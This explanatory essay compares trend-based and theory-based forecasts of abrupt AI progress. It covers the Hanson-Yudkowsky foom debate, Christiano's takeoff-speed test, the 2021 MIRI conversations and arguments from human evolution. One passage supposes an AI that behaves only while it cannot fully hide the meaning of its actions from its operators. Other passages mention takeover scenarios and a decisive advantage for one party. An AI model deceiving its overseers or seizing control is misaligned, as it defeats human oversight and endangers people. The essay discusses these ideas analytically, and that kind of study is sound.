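# Theory versus trend extrapolation in forecasting abrupt AI progress

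## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how abruptly it will advance, as well as when. Some expect each generation of AI systems to improve modestly on the last until they match and then exceed people at most intellectual work. Others expect limited systems to be followed, within a short time, by one far more capable than any before it. The forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and the superhuman systems that might follow.

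The two camps also reason differently. Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast some quantity has grown and continuing the line. The alternative is to start from a deep theory, a simple general account of how something works that its holders apply to cases nobody has yet observed. For example, someone heating a kettle can read a thermometer every thirty seconds and, without knowing any physics, predict quite accurately how hot the water will be in a minute. But continuing that line will eventually lead them to predict 110 degrees. Someone who knows the physics of boiling can predict that the temperature will stop near 100, but needs the readings to predict when. AI has no measure of progress that everyone accepts, and no theory as well established as thermodynamics.

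### The vocabulary

The usual definition of a discontinuity comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The group's example is computer chess, where ratings jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress in 2007. AI Impacts acknowledges that deciding how to draw the earlier trend line requires judgment. It also excludes first appearances, such as a company building its first scooter, because going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress but is not interesting.

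Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes this from timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AGI in forty years and a takeoff lasting a week, or AGI next year and a takeoff lasting a decade.

"Fast" and "slow" describe how long a takeoff lasts, but writers define them very differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, preferred an economic test. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every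 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an upheaval.

Foom is an informal name for very rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI over hours to months and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. Similarly, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, sound loops between them and gets louder within about a second, until the amplifier reaches its limit. A foom would cause a fast takeoff, but a takeoff could also be fast without one, for instance if human researchers found a much better way to build AI.

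An inside view is a forecast based on the particular workings of the case. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might list the jobs, estimate how long each will take and conclude that the work will take six weeks. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, so the couple would instead ask ten neighbors how long their kitchens took. The neighbors' kitchens are the reference class, and if seven of the ten took more than three months, the base rate of such delays is 70%. A different reference class, such as kitchens in old houses only, might give a different rate.

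*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, applies the terms "inside view" and "outside view", which it credits to Daniel Kahneman, to forecasts of AI. Its inside-view example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which modeled the computation that powerful AI would need and gave a 15% chance of its arrival by 2036. Its outside-view example is a 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson, who deliberately ignored how AI works, reasoned from reference classes and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. The two forecasts were of somewhat different things. The distinction between inside and outside views does not neatly match the one between theory and trend extrapolation. Cotra's inside-view model relies heavily on trends in computing costs and algorithmic improvement, and a theorist was one of its fiercest critics.

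### Fast, discontinuous and disproportionate

People often make three claims about AI progress together: that it is fast, that it is discontinuous in time, and that a small gain in capability can have a disproportionate effect on the world. Each can be true without the others, as some invented numbers show.

| Year | Score that quadruples | Score that creeps, then jumps | Score that rises steadily | Effect of the steady score on the world |
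|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 102 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 104 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 106 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 256 | 120 | 14 | 70 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 122 | 15 | 75 |

The quadrupling score is fast, gaining 768 points in the last year, three times its total at the start of that year. But it contains no discontinuity, because anyone who had noticed the fourfold growth by year 4 would have forecast 256 and 1,024 exactly. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the same early points would have been very surprised, so identifying a discontinuity depends on a judgment about the past trend. The creeping score is slow, rising by barely a fifth over the whole period, but it has a discontinuity in year 5, when it gains 14 points, equal to seven years of progress at its usual 2 points a year.

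The last two columns show disproportion, with capability rising by one point every year while its effect goes from 2 to 70 in a single step. Similarly, a key with four of its five notches right does not open the door at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist most closely associated with the abrupt view, relied on a claim of this kind in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, where he denied that a design with 95% of the eventual technology must have at least 10% of the eventual impact.

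Speed and disproportion can also combine. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of improvement is constant, but the effects jump abruptly. So it means little to claim that progress will or will not be discontinuous without specifying the measure.

A forecast also needs to state what the measure is plotted against. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not jump relative to the inputs that produce them, chiefly computing power, data and research effort, but they make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capabilities would then jump over a short period while staying on trend relative to the effort spent.

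### Why the shape of progress matters

Suppose that tests first detect a fault in AI systems that score 50, and that the fault becomes dangerous in systems that score 100. If scores quadruple every year, developers have six months between noticing the fault and needing a fix. If scores rise by 2 points a year, they have twenty-five years. If one new system takes the score from 40 to 160, they have no time, because they never had a system between 50 and 100 to test.

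AI companies base much of their safety planning on the expectation that the intermediate systems will exist. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. In that case, it would make sense to practice by treating today's systems with more caution than their power warrants, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it favors "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system and learning from its use how to make the next one safe.

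*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, objects that "continuous" in AI forecasting means on trend, but people keep taking it to mean slow and gradual. The essay gives its author's views, not necessarily MIRI's. OpenAI itself expects transformative effects to begin within a few years, and expects the world to eventually differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Predicting an upheaval of that size does not make it manageable. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every millimeter but still unsafe to ski down.

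The objection is a good one against anyone who infers safety from continuity alone. It has less force against Shah and colleagues, who say that automated research might leave very little calendar time to react. They use continuity to limit what they must prepare for now. They can build defenses against the capabilities that the next few steps of scaling could plausibly bring, rather than against an arbitrarily powerful system. Their approach can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are not too large (no leap from helpless to reliable in one step), not too frequent, and confined to narrow skills. To deal with the shortage of time, they propose having AI do much of the safety work, so that testing speeds up along with the development of the systems being tested. That works only if the AI systems doing this work are trustworthy by then, and the MIRI essay criticizes a similar OpenAI plan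 on this ground.

Whether progress is abrupt or gradual also affects who will be in control. AI Impacts lists two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single all-important moment of deployment. In Alexander's account, whoever has the first system produced by an abrupt jump could direct events alone, relying on theory prepared in advance with no trial and error to correct it. Gradual progress gives governments time to notice and act, and leaves the outcome to the usual competition among companies and states. People who expect gradual progress therefore have more reason to work on policy and less reason to perfect every technical detail beforehand.

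### The debate from 2008 to 2021

The idea of a sudden takeoff is nearly as old as AI research. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and guessed that the transition would be very short. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began the modern argument over method in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had published a post called "Outside View of the Singularity" that June, and one of Yudkowsky's contributions was titled "The Weak Inside View".

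*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, which start on 12 November 2008 with Hanson's thought experiment about a company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could do something similar. Hanson thought gains would spread among many competitors, as they had in the farming and industrial revolutions. Both men expected AI to bring enormous change, but much of their disagreement was about whether it would be local, with one project outrunning the rest of the world. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts, on Hanson's scenario of computer-emulated human brains, and James Miller wrote one. An online reference entry named after the book (Dai and Crowley) records that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and that Hanson returned to the subject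 in 2014.

Christiano took over the gradualist side with "Takeoff Speeds", published on the blog The Sideways View on 24 February 2018. He shifted attention to the years before superintelligence and to how much weaker AI would already have changed the world by then. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky answered the essay at length three years later, in a series of chatroom conversations that ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. On 14 September, at the request of the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage and then argued with Christiano directly. MIRI's index to the series labels the two positions "hard" and "soft" takeoff. Bensinger and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued broadly on Yudkowsky's side.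 Cotra joined the later rounds, closer to Christiano's view, and Shulman came back to discuss trend lines and the economic effects of AI.

Other conversations in the series were mainly about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. In them, Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's central concept, consequentialism (choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and preferring some outcomes to others), was much use for predicting what powerful AI would do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, talked with Soares and Yudkowsky about how an AGI might think. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind strategy, debated alignment failures with Yudkowsky in November. The index also lists a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, dated 19 October, that argues against forecasts like Cotra's, and Holden Karnofsky's 23 December reply defending her method.

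## The case for reasoning from a theory of intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares expect abrupt progress because of what they think intelligence is, more than because of how any graph has moved. Their reasoning forms a chain:

1. To solve hard enough problems, a system has to search for actions that lead to a particular outcome. Developers who optimize AI systems hard for outcomes will therefore tend to get systems that plan towards outcomes.
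2. The structure that makes planning work is simple, and much the same from one problem to the next. A system that acquires it for some problems can use it on many others.
3. Designing AI is one of those other problems. A system that is good enough at it can improve itself, and the improved version can do so again.

If all of this holds, ability could rise far above trend soon after some system acquires the general structure, and a chart of earlier systems would not show when to expect this. Yudkowsky is wary of such summaries. In his September 2021 conversations with Ngo, he asked readers not to present any single idea as his main argument, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doubts. He argued about self-improvement in 2008 because Hanson was skeptical of it, and later about planning because other people had trouble with that idea.

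### Planning, and why it should generalize

Planning, as Yudkowsky describes it, does not require anything humanlike. A system considers possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results and picks an action whose result scores high. A cat does a crude version of this when it hunts. Wherever the mouse starts, the cat's movements tend to end with a caught mouse, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing had selected those movements for their results.

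Yudkowsky compares a stock of fixed responses to a book of regulations. The world is so complicated that the book would need an unmanageable number of rules to reliably get a bureaucrat to the right result. But someone who understands the situation and wants the result can work out the details as they come up. Yudkowsky also appeals to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent wastes resources it values unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility.

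Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. When Ngo asked why this should produce planners rather than something else that scores well, Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard one optimizes, so he does not claim that every trained system plans. A hard problem contains many subproblems. Training could in principle find a separate solution to each, but he expects it to first find a set of overlapping patterns that handles them all.

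Yudkowsky explains why such patterns would generalize by imagining a system that drives red cars. Even without training on blue cars, it would be very close to driving them, because the two tasks share almost everything. He thinks that proving theorems, designing machines and outwitting people also have much more in common than they appear to. He points out that the human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so people design cars using parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes.

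Ngo doubted that this went as far as Yudkowsky thought. The visual cortex recognizes objects without obviously searching for outcomes. An AI might likewise understand science better than people do while lacking long-term memory or large-scale goals, if its training never rewarded them. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how separate they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears and would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Since ignorance can lead to either error, the argument needs direct evidence that the shared structure exists. Yudkowsky also granted that an AI could perhaps become superhuman at proving theorems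 without becoming a general planner.

Some critics object that intelligence is a bundle of skills, so it makes little sense to call one system smarter than another. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that the two are equally intelligent. Their argument requires only that AI is improving at an ever-wider range of skills. This is easier to defend than the claim that a single structure underlies those skills, but it gives less reason to expect a sudden jump in capability.

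### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the most careful statement of the argument for self-improvement, which it treats as an investment problem. An AI uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, which then let it think better. The outcome depends on how much improvement the AI gets for the thinking it invests.

If each round of improvement leads to only a smaller one, progress slows to a stop, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If returns resemble those of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, AI speeds up growth gradually. He calls this "intelligence combustion" and attributes the view, roughly, to Hanson. If each round leads to a larger one, and the rounds are short, the result is an explosion. He takes these terms from nuclear chain reactions but says he is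 not arguing by analogy.

Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that the 18-month figure depends on how fast human engineers think, so nobody should expect it to stay the same once faster engineers take over. He doesn't believe that speeds would actually become infinite, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

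Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would be high comes largely from human ancestry. If each gain in brainpower had been ten times as hard to evolve as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Evolution also produced these gains through random mutation, without foresight. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge, speed up or redesign their brains, whereas an AI might do all three to itself. He concluded that a self-improving system should either get stuck at a low level, as every AI had by then, or start improving rapidly, and that anything in between was unlikely.

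Yudkowsky acknowledged evidence against his position. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in playing strength. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but he suspected that annual progress in many fields had stayed about constant. He called his own comparison of ancestral species "incredibly oversimplified" and asked for models that would account for all these observations at once. Later quantitative work attempted this. By 2021 he had also admitted surprise at how far AI capabilities had grown without any self-improvement.

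Christiano also expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the process will start slowly. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, he proposed asking of any AI system how long it would take to foom on its own. He guessed that this time halves each year. At that rate, a system that would need two years would arrive about thirteen years before one that would need two hours, so it would have transformed the world long before the faster system existed.

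Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long the first AI system able to foom would take to do so. Weaker systems would never foom, however long they ran. Christiano expects the first capable system to take a long time and later ones to take progressively less, while Yudkowsky expects even the first to foom quickly.

### From technology to thinking to impact

In "Takeoff Speeds," Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world almost as much. In the commentary that opens his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will have come first, at least in some sense, but denies that its impact must have been only slightly smaller. He sees room for a jump both in how technology produces thinking ability and in how thinking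 ability produces effects in the world.

Technical insights do not contribute evenly to an AI's ability to think. A design with nineteen of the twenty critical insights need not have 95% of the final design's ability, because the missing insight may be what makes the others work. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He argues that it added only a little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in computer Go.

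How much an AI's thinking affects the world depends on obstacles outside the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave, since they would catch it. If it becomes certain that it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so a small gain in ability has completely changed its incentives. By contrast, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves almost nothing if regulators still take years to approve it.

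An AI that can redesign itself can use its intelligence to improve the technology it runs on. Because each improvement can help it make further ones, two systems that differ slightly may differ enormously a month later.

Yudkowsky also asks for examples of the pattern that Christiano relies on. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

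These cases show that the inference is invalid, as he intended, but not how often to expect a jump, and Christiano's defense is mainly about frequency. Christiano thinks large jumps happen where few people have been working, as in Go. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects a competitive industry to have invested trillions of dollars and found the easy improvements. Somebody would already have built a slightly worse system, because they could have made a fortune from it.

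Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from the edge of a large field, where there is little investment. The Wright brothers' work on aircraft was a tiny part of all the work on transport at the time. He can imagine an AI industry so efficient that no valuable approach goes unexplored, but he thinks people who forecast one need to explain how they know it will exist.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint is about the burden of proof. As he reads "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, shows that each argument for a jump is inconclusive, and then returns to the default. Someone could write the reverse essay, which assumed a fast takeoff and found every argument for a slow one inconclusive. Yudkowsky holds that smoothness is a specific claim about how effort turns into ability and ability into impact, and needs evidence like any other claim. He is right,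 but Christiano has evidence from the record of other technologies. Christiano repeatedly asked him to name one besides nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact he expects from AI. Yudkowsky named the Wright brothers' aircraft. Christiano answered that it had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation had become an industry in the meantime.

### The argument from human evolution

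Yudkowsky repeatedly cited the human species as a counterexample to smooth progress. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, and natural selection changes a species slowly. By his 2013 figures, a mutation that confers a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 15,000 years at twenty years a generation. Many mutations can spread at once, but he infers that evolution cannot have added very many genes to the common ancestor's design.

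The gain in ability was nevertheless enormous and broad. People build nuclear power plants and spacecraft with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, although no ancestor had more children by being good at building either. Yudkowsky concludes that some possible designs for a mind are ones where a small change adds a great many abilities at once. Evolution found one such design blindly, so AI developers could find one too. Chimpanzees fell just short of it and did not get a proportionate share of the benefits, since they have made no progress toward spaceflight.

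Yudkowsky and Soares give the current version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the supplement to their book. They write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but ours are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. Our brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They infer that our ancestors crossed some threshold, which may have involved communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. Since we don't know what the threshold was, we can't tell how close AI is to a similar one.

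They add that AI models can easily be made four times larger. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. But that roughly thousandfold increase amounts to five quadruplings, and none of them produced a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to where a threshold might be.

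Christiano's first reply, in "Takeoff Speeds", is that evolution did not select for the ability to produce science or technology. Selection gradually changes the traits being selected for, but other traits can change abruptly. A plant breeder who cares only about sweetness might see the fruit suddenly change color. AI developers do care about general usefulness, so Christiano expects them to build in generality as early as they can, while their systems are still weak.

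Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would first become general at a level below that of humans. He agreed that the path should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, but pointed out that a different path need not be smooth. If a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain can make it far more general, that is a fact about brains, whatever process made the change. This defends the claim that such designs exist, but leaves open how long developers would take to reach one, because evolution's route is a poor guide to how long people would take when they are aiming for generality.

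Christiano also thinks that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size and number of neurons. When Cotra asked what would follow if that were so, Yudkowsky said that the world would be very different, and that intelligence would be less dangerous by default if more of the same material predictably produced more of it. Christiano argued that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, so whatever makes humans special had probably begun before the human and chimpanzee lines split. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among people, he estimated that chimpanzees are about four standard deviations below humans, which would make a chimpanzee equivalent to a human with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky called this comparison blatantly false.

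Yudkowsky replied that elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. If brain size were enough for human-level intelligence, elephants should have reached it before us. Large dinosaurs should have reached it even earlier, because a big animal can feed a bigger brain with a smaller share of its food. He concluded that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth having.

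Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Christiano added that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and that a smart elephant might well have evolved within a hundred million years if primates had not become intelligent first. Much depends on how strongly evolution favored intelligence in each of these animals. Cotra asked for a calculation of how fast brains should have grown if size were the main factor, but Yudkowsky did not have one ready.

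Cotra then pointed out that elephants and dinosaurs show, at most, that algorithms improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not that they improved greatly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major improvement after the split in the same way, though he still expected evolution to have made many changes to brain circuitry in that period. This concession is significant because, if the good algorithms came first and brains grew afterward, the human case resembles scaling up a design that already works, and people can measure AI's progress as they scale it. There could still be a threshold along the way, but the case for a sudden late insight is weaker.

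Size and algorithms may also have worked together, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored the energy saving and the brain would have shrunk. But our ancestors' brains kept growing, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light overall. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this argument shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

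Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) points out that the great leap in human abilities came long after our ancestors diverged from those of chimpanzees. Hanson's rough dates, which Yudkowsky quotes, put the first humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Most of the visible gap between humans and chimpanzees is therefore very recent, and knowledge that people accumulated and passed on must account for much of it.

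Yudkowsky answers that once brains were general enough, culture could advance very fast because it needed no new genes. But if most of the gain came from culture, AI may already have much of that benefit, because developers train it on what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the start. They suggest that long-term memory and continuous learning might instead make something "click".

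### The economy, and the years before a jump

Yudkowsky expects world output to fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. In 2021 he pictured growth continuing at about 5% a year until everyone falls over dead within three seconds. World output combines so many activities, with so many bottlenecks between them, that a leap in any one of them barely moves the total. Much of the economy also can't make use of improvements. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations is nearly worthless, and the laws that stop people from building cheap houses would also stop an AI that could build them. He thinks output will leave its trend only when an AI is powerful enough to ignore the existing economy and build its own.

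This forecast depends more on Yudkowsky's view of governments than on his theory of intelligence. He said that in a world with open borders and looser rules on housing and medicine, AI might well double output first. Christiano answered that early growth would come from chips, factories, solar panels and robots, and that some country would surely allow it. Cotra added that hardware design and logistics are lightly regulated and hidden from consumers. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not rule out AI raising growth to 10% a year before the end, though he would count that in Christiano's favor.

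Yudkowsky claims to know little about how AI will progress while it is near the human level. He compares its progress to a rocket leaving the atmosphere, with turbulence early on and a smoother flight higher up. He expects very powerful minds to resemble one another in whatever makes them good at planning, while minds near the human level still have many quirks left by the process that produced them. He therefore said he should not be surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano expected Codex's revenue to start below $10 million a year and then perhaps double annually.

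Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not decline to make such predictions and also say that events kept surprising gradualists. The objection is fair, because a theory that allows almost anything before the end might still be right about the end, but what happens in the meantime doesn't support it.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on abruptness in their 2025 supplement. They acknowledge that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, has followed a roughly exponential curve. Asked whether AI will cross critical thresholds and take off, they answer "Probably". But they say their argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone requires only that AI keep getting better, at whatever speed, at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They treat a possible jump mainly as a reason to act early, since an AI slightly better than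 people at everything might leave very little time to respond. Evidence of smooth progress therefore weakens their forecast of a fast takeoff but not their claim that superintelligent AI would be lethal.

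## The case for extrapolating trends and base rates

Christiano, Hanson and Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, all start from how other technologies developed and ask why AI should be different, but they have different reasons for expecting gradual progress. Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of tools and knowledge, which many people improve through many small innovations. Christiano rejects many of Hanson's claims about how messy minds are, and thinks they distract from a stronger argument about how people compete to build useful things. Grace relies on base rates. She and her colleagues reviewed the usual arguments for a jump around AGI, including those based on human evolution and self-improvement. None convinced them that a large jump was more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, though they called the question open.

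### Hanson's rule and the weak inside view

In December 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" that people invent new abstractions far too easily. He proposed that they first try them on familiar cases, where they know enough to notice mistakes, and trust only the ones that work there when reasoning about the distant future, where nobody can check them. Economists had tested their accounts of growth against data on many countries and industries, but hardly anyone had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization in this way.

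Yudkowsky had described a similar clash a few weeks earlier in "The Weak Inside View". Hanson had once suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves, which surprised Yudkowsky because he had never thought of the theory as something that should produce numbers. He accepted that past cases are the best guide when the same causes apply, as with one kitchen renovation and the next. When the causes change, he argued, the old numbers no longer apply, and a forecaster can only reason loosely about the new causes. This reasoning, which he called the weak inside view, may show the direction and rough scale of events, but not dates or curves. He thought forecasting AI that redesigns itself required this approach.

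Yudkowsky's reply explains why his theory gives no growth curve, but the theory still needs to be tested. He later looked for tests in human ancestry and computer chess. Hanson's rule favors concepts that fit the available data, which is a weakness because in 2008 all the data came from a world in which people did the research.

### Why crowded fields rarely jump

Christiano relies on two generalizations that he says usually hold, with some exceptions. When many people work on a problem and make slow, steady progress, giant jumps are rare and account for little of the total progress. When an advance would be worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would be worth an enormous amount, so Christiano expects very many people to work on it and thinks it will probably arrive without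 a giant jump.

A newcomer to a neglected field can make a large gain by doing something fairly obvious that nobody had bothered to do. Once a field is crowded, a new idea usually adds a little to a system that is already good. Christiano thinks most inventions, like aircraft, become industries before they matter to the world, so the large jumps come early.

EfficientZero, a program that built on DeepMind's MuZero, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, MuZero would have needed four times as much. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano answered that DeepMind had apparently not designed MuZero to learn from so little play, and that a much smaller academic group had held the previous record. He guessed that programs had become about four times more efficient at this task one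 year, two times the next, and four times the year after. He would have given a jump like EfficientZero's at least a one in ten chance. He said Yudkowsky would gain much from such cases only if he gave them higher odds in advance without losing as much whenever nothing dramatic happened.

Christiano ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from very little play, language modeling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modeling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these. He estimated that even language modeling in 2021 was between 1,000 and 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He also said that an important application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if EfficientZero's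 method had turned out to be crucial for getting robots to work.

When Yudkowsky asked whether this argument depended on AGI coming from mainstream AI research, Christiano agreed that something like that was essential. If AGI instead came from an area few people had worked on, his generalizations would allow a large jump. He thought this unlikely because investors would notice a promising method early. Even a method that needed four times as much data as the best alternative would attract a lot of excitement if it worked on tasks people cared about.

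Yudkowsky doubted that investors had such foresight. He thought markets had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier, even though far more people can trade shares than can build AI. Christiano's argument still holds if investors sometimes react late, since it requires only that the field be crowded by the time AI nears transformative power. AI has since attracted enormous investment, which supports that part of the argument. But most of the money goes to methods that already work, and the decisive idea could come from somewhere else.

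### When AI research overtakes human research

Christiano reasons about self-improvement in the same way. AI tends to get gradually better at the tasks people measure, and making AI progress without human help is one more task. He therefore expects the time an AI system would need to foom on its own to fall along a smooth curve. He guessed that this time halves each year, based on the combined rate of hardware and software progress. For software, he cited an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved in a little over a year.

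At first, nobody would leave research to AI alone, because human researchers would make faster progress. AI-driven research overtakes human research when the two are about equally fast. In the invented example below, people double the power of AI once a year. AI alone would at first need eight years for a doubling, and that time halves every year.

| Year | Time AI alone would need for one doubling | Doublings per year, people and AI together | AI's share of the progress |
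|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 1.125 | 11% |
| 1 | 4 years | 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 year | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 months | 3 | 67% |

The crossover in year 3 is not sudden, since AI was already responsible for a third of the progress in year 2. The table adds the two contributions but leaves out how faster progress would shorten the next halving. Christiano expects people and AI to work better together than separately, which would speed up progress even earlier.

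He also considered a more abrupt version, in which AI doesn't help human researchers or affect the economy before the crossover. Each doubling takes a year until then, the next takes six months, and the one after that takes three, much as in Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the computers they improve. Christiano called this scenario unlikely but coherent, and the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. So even if AI's research ability rises smoothly, the world could change abruptly soon after the crossover.

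The curve for time to foom can't extend back to systems too weak to foom at all. Yudkowsky's example was the language model GPT-3. If the time to foom halved every year, GPT-3 should be able to match a system from thirty years later, given 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as long. Neither he nor Christiano believed it could. No system in 2021 could foom, so Christiano had no measurements of the time to foom and was inferring the curve's shape from other tasks.

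### The output-doubling test

Output that doubles in *n* years grows by an average factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output grows by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it first grows by 100% in one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mentions a parallel version in which output doubles over eight years (about 9% a year) before it first doubles over two (about 41% a year).

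Suppose output grows by 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in successive years, then by 100%. It more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years, then by 30%, then by 100%, it rises by only 42% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

The test concerns the years before superintelligence, and Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress in those years because AI would have a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky found this misleading because it compares two futures in which superintelligence arrives on the same date, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later.

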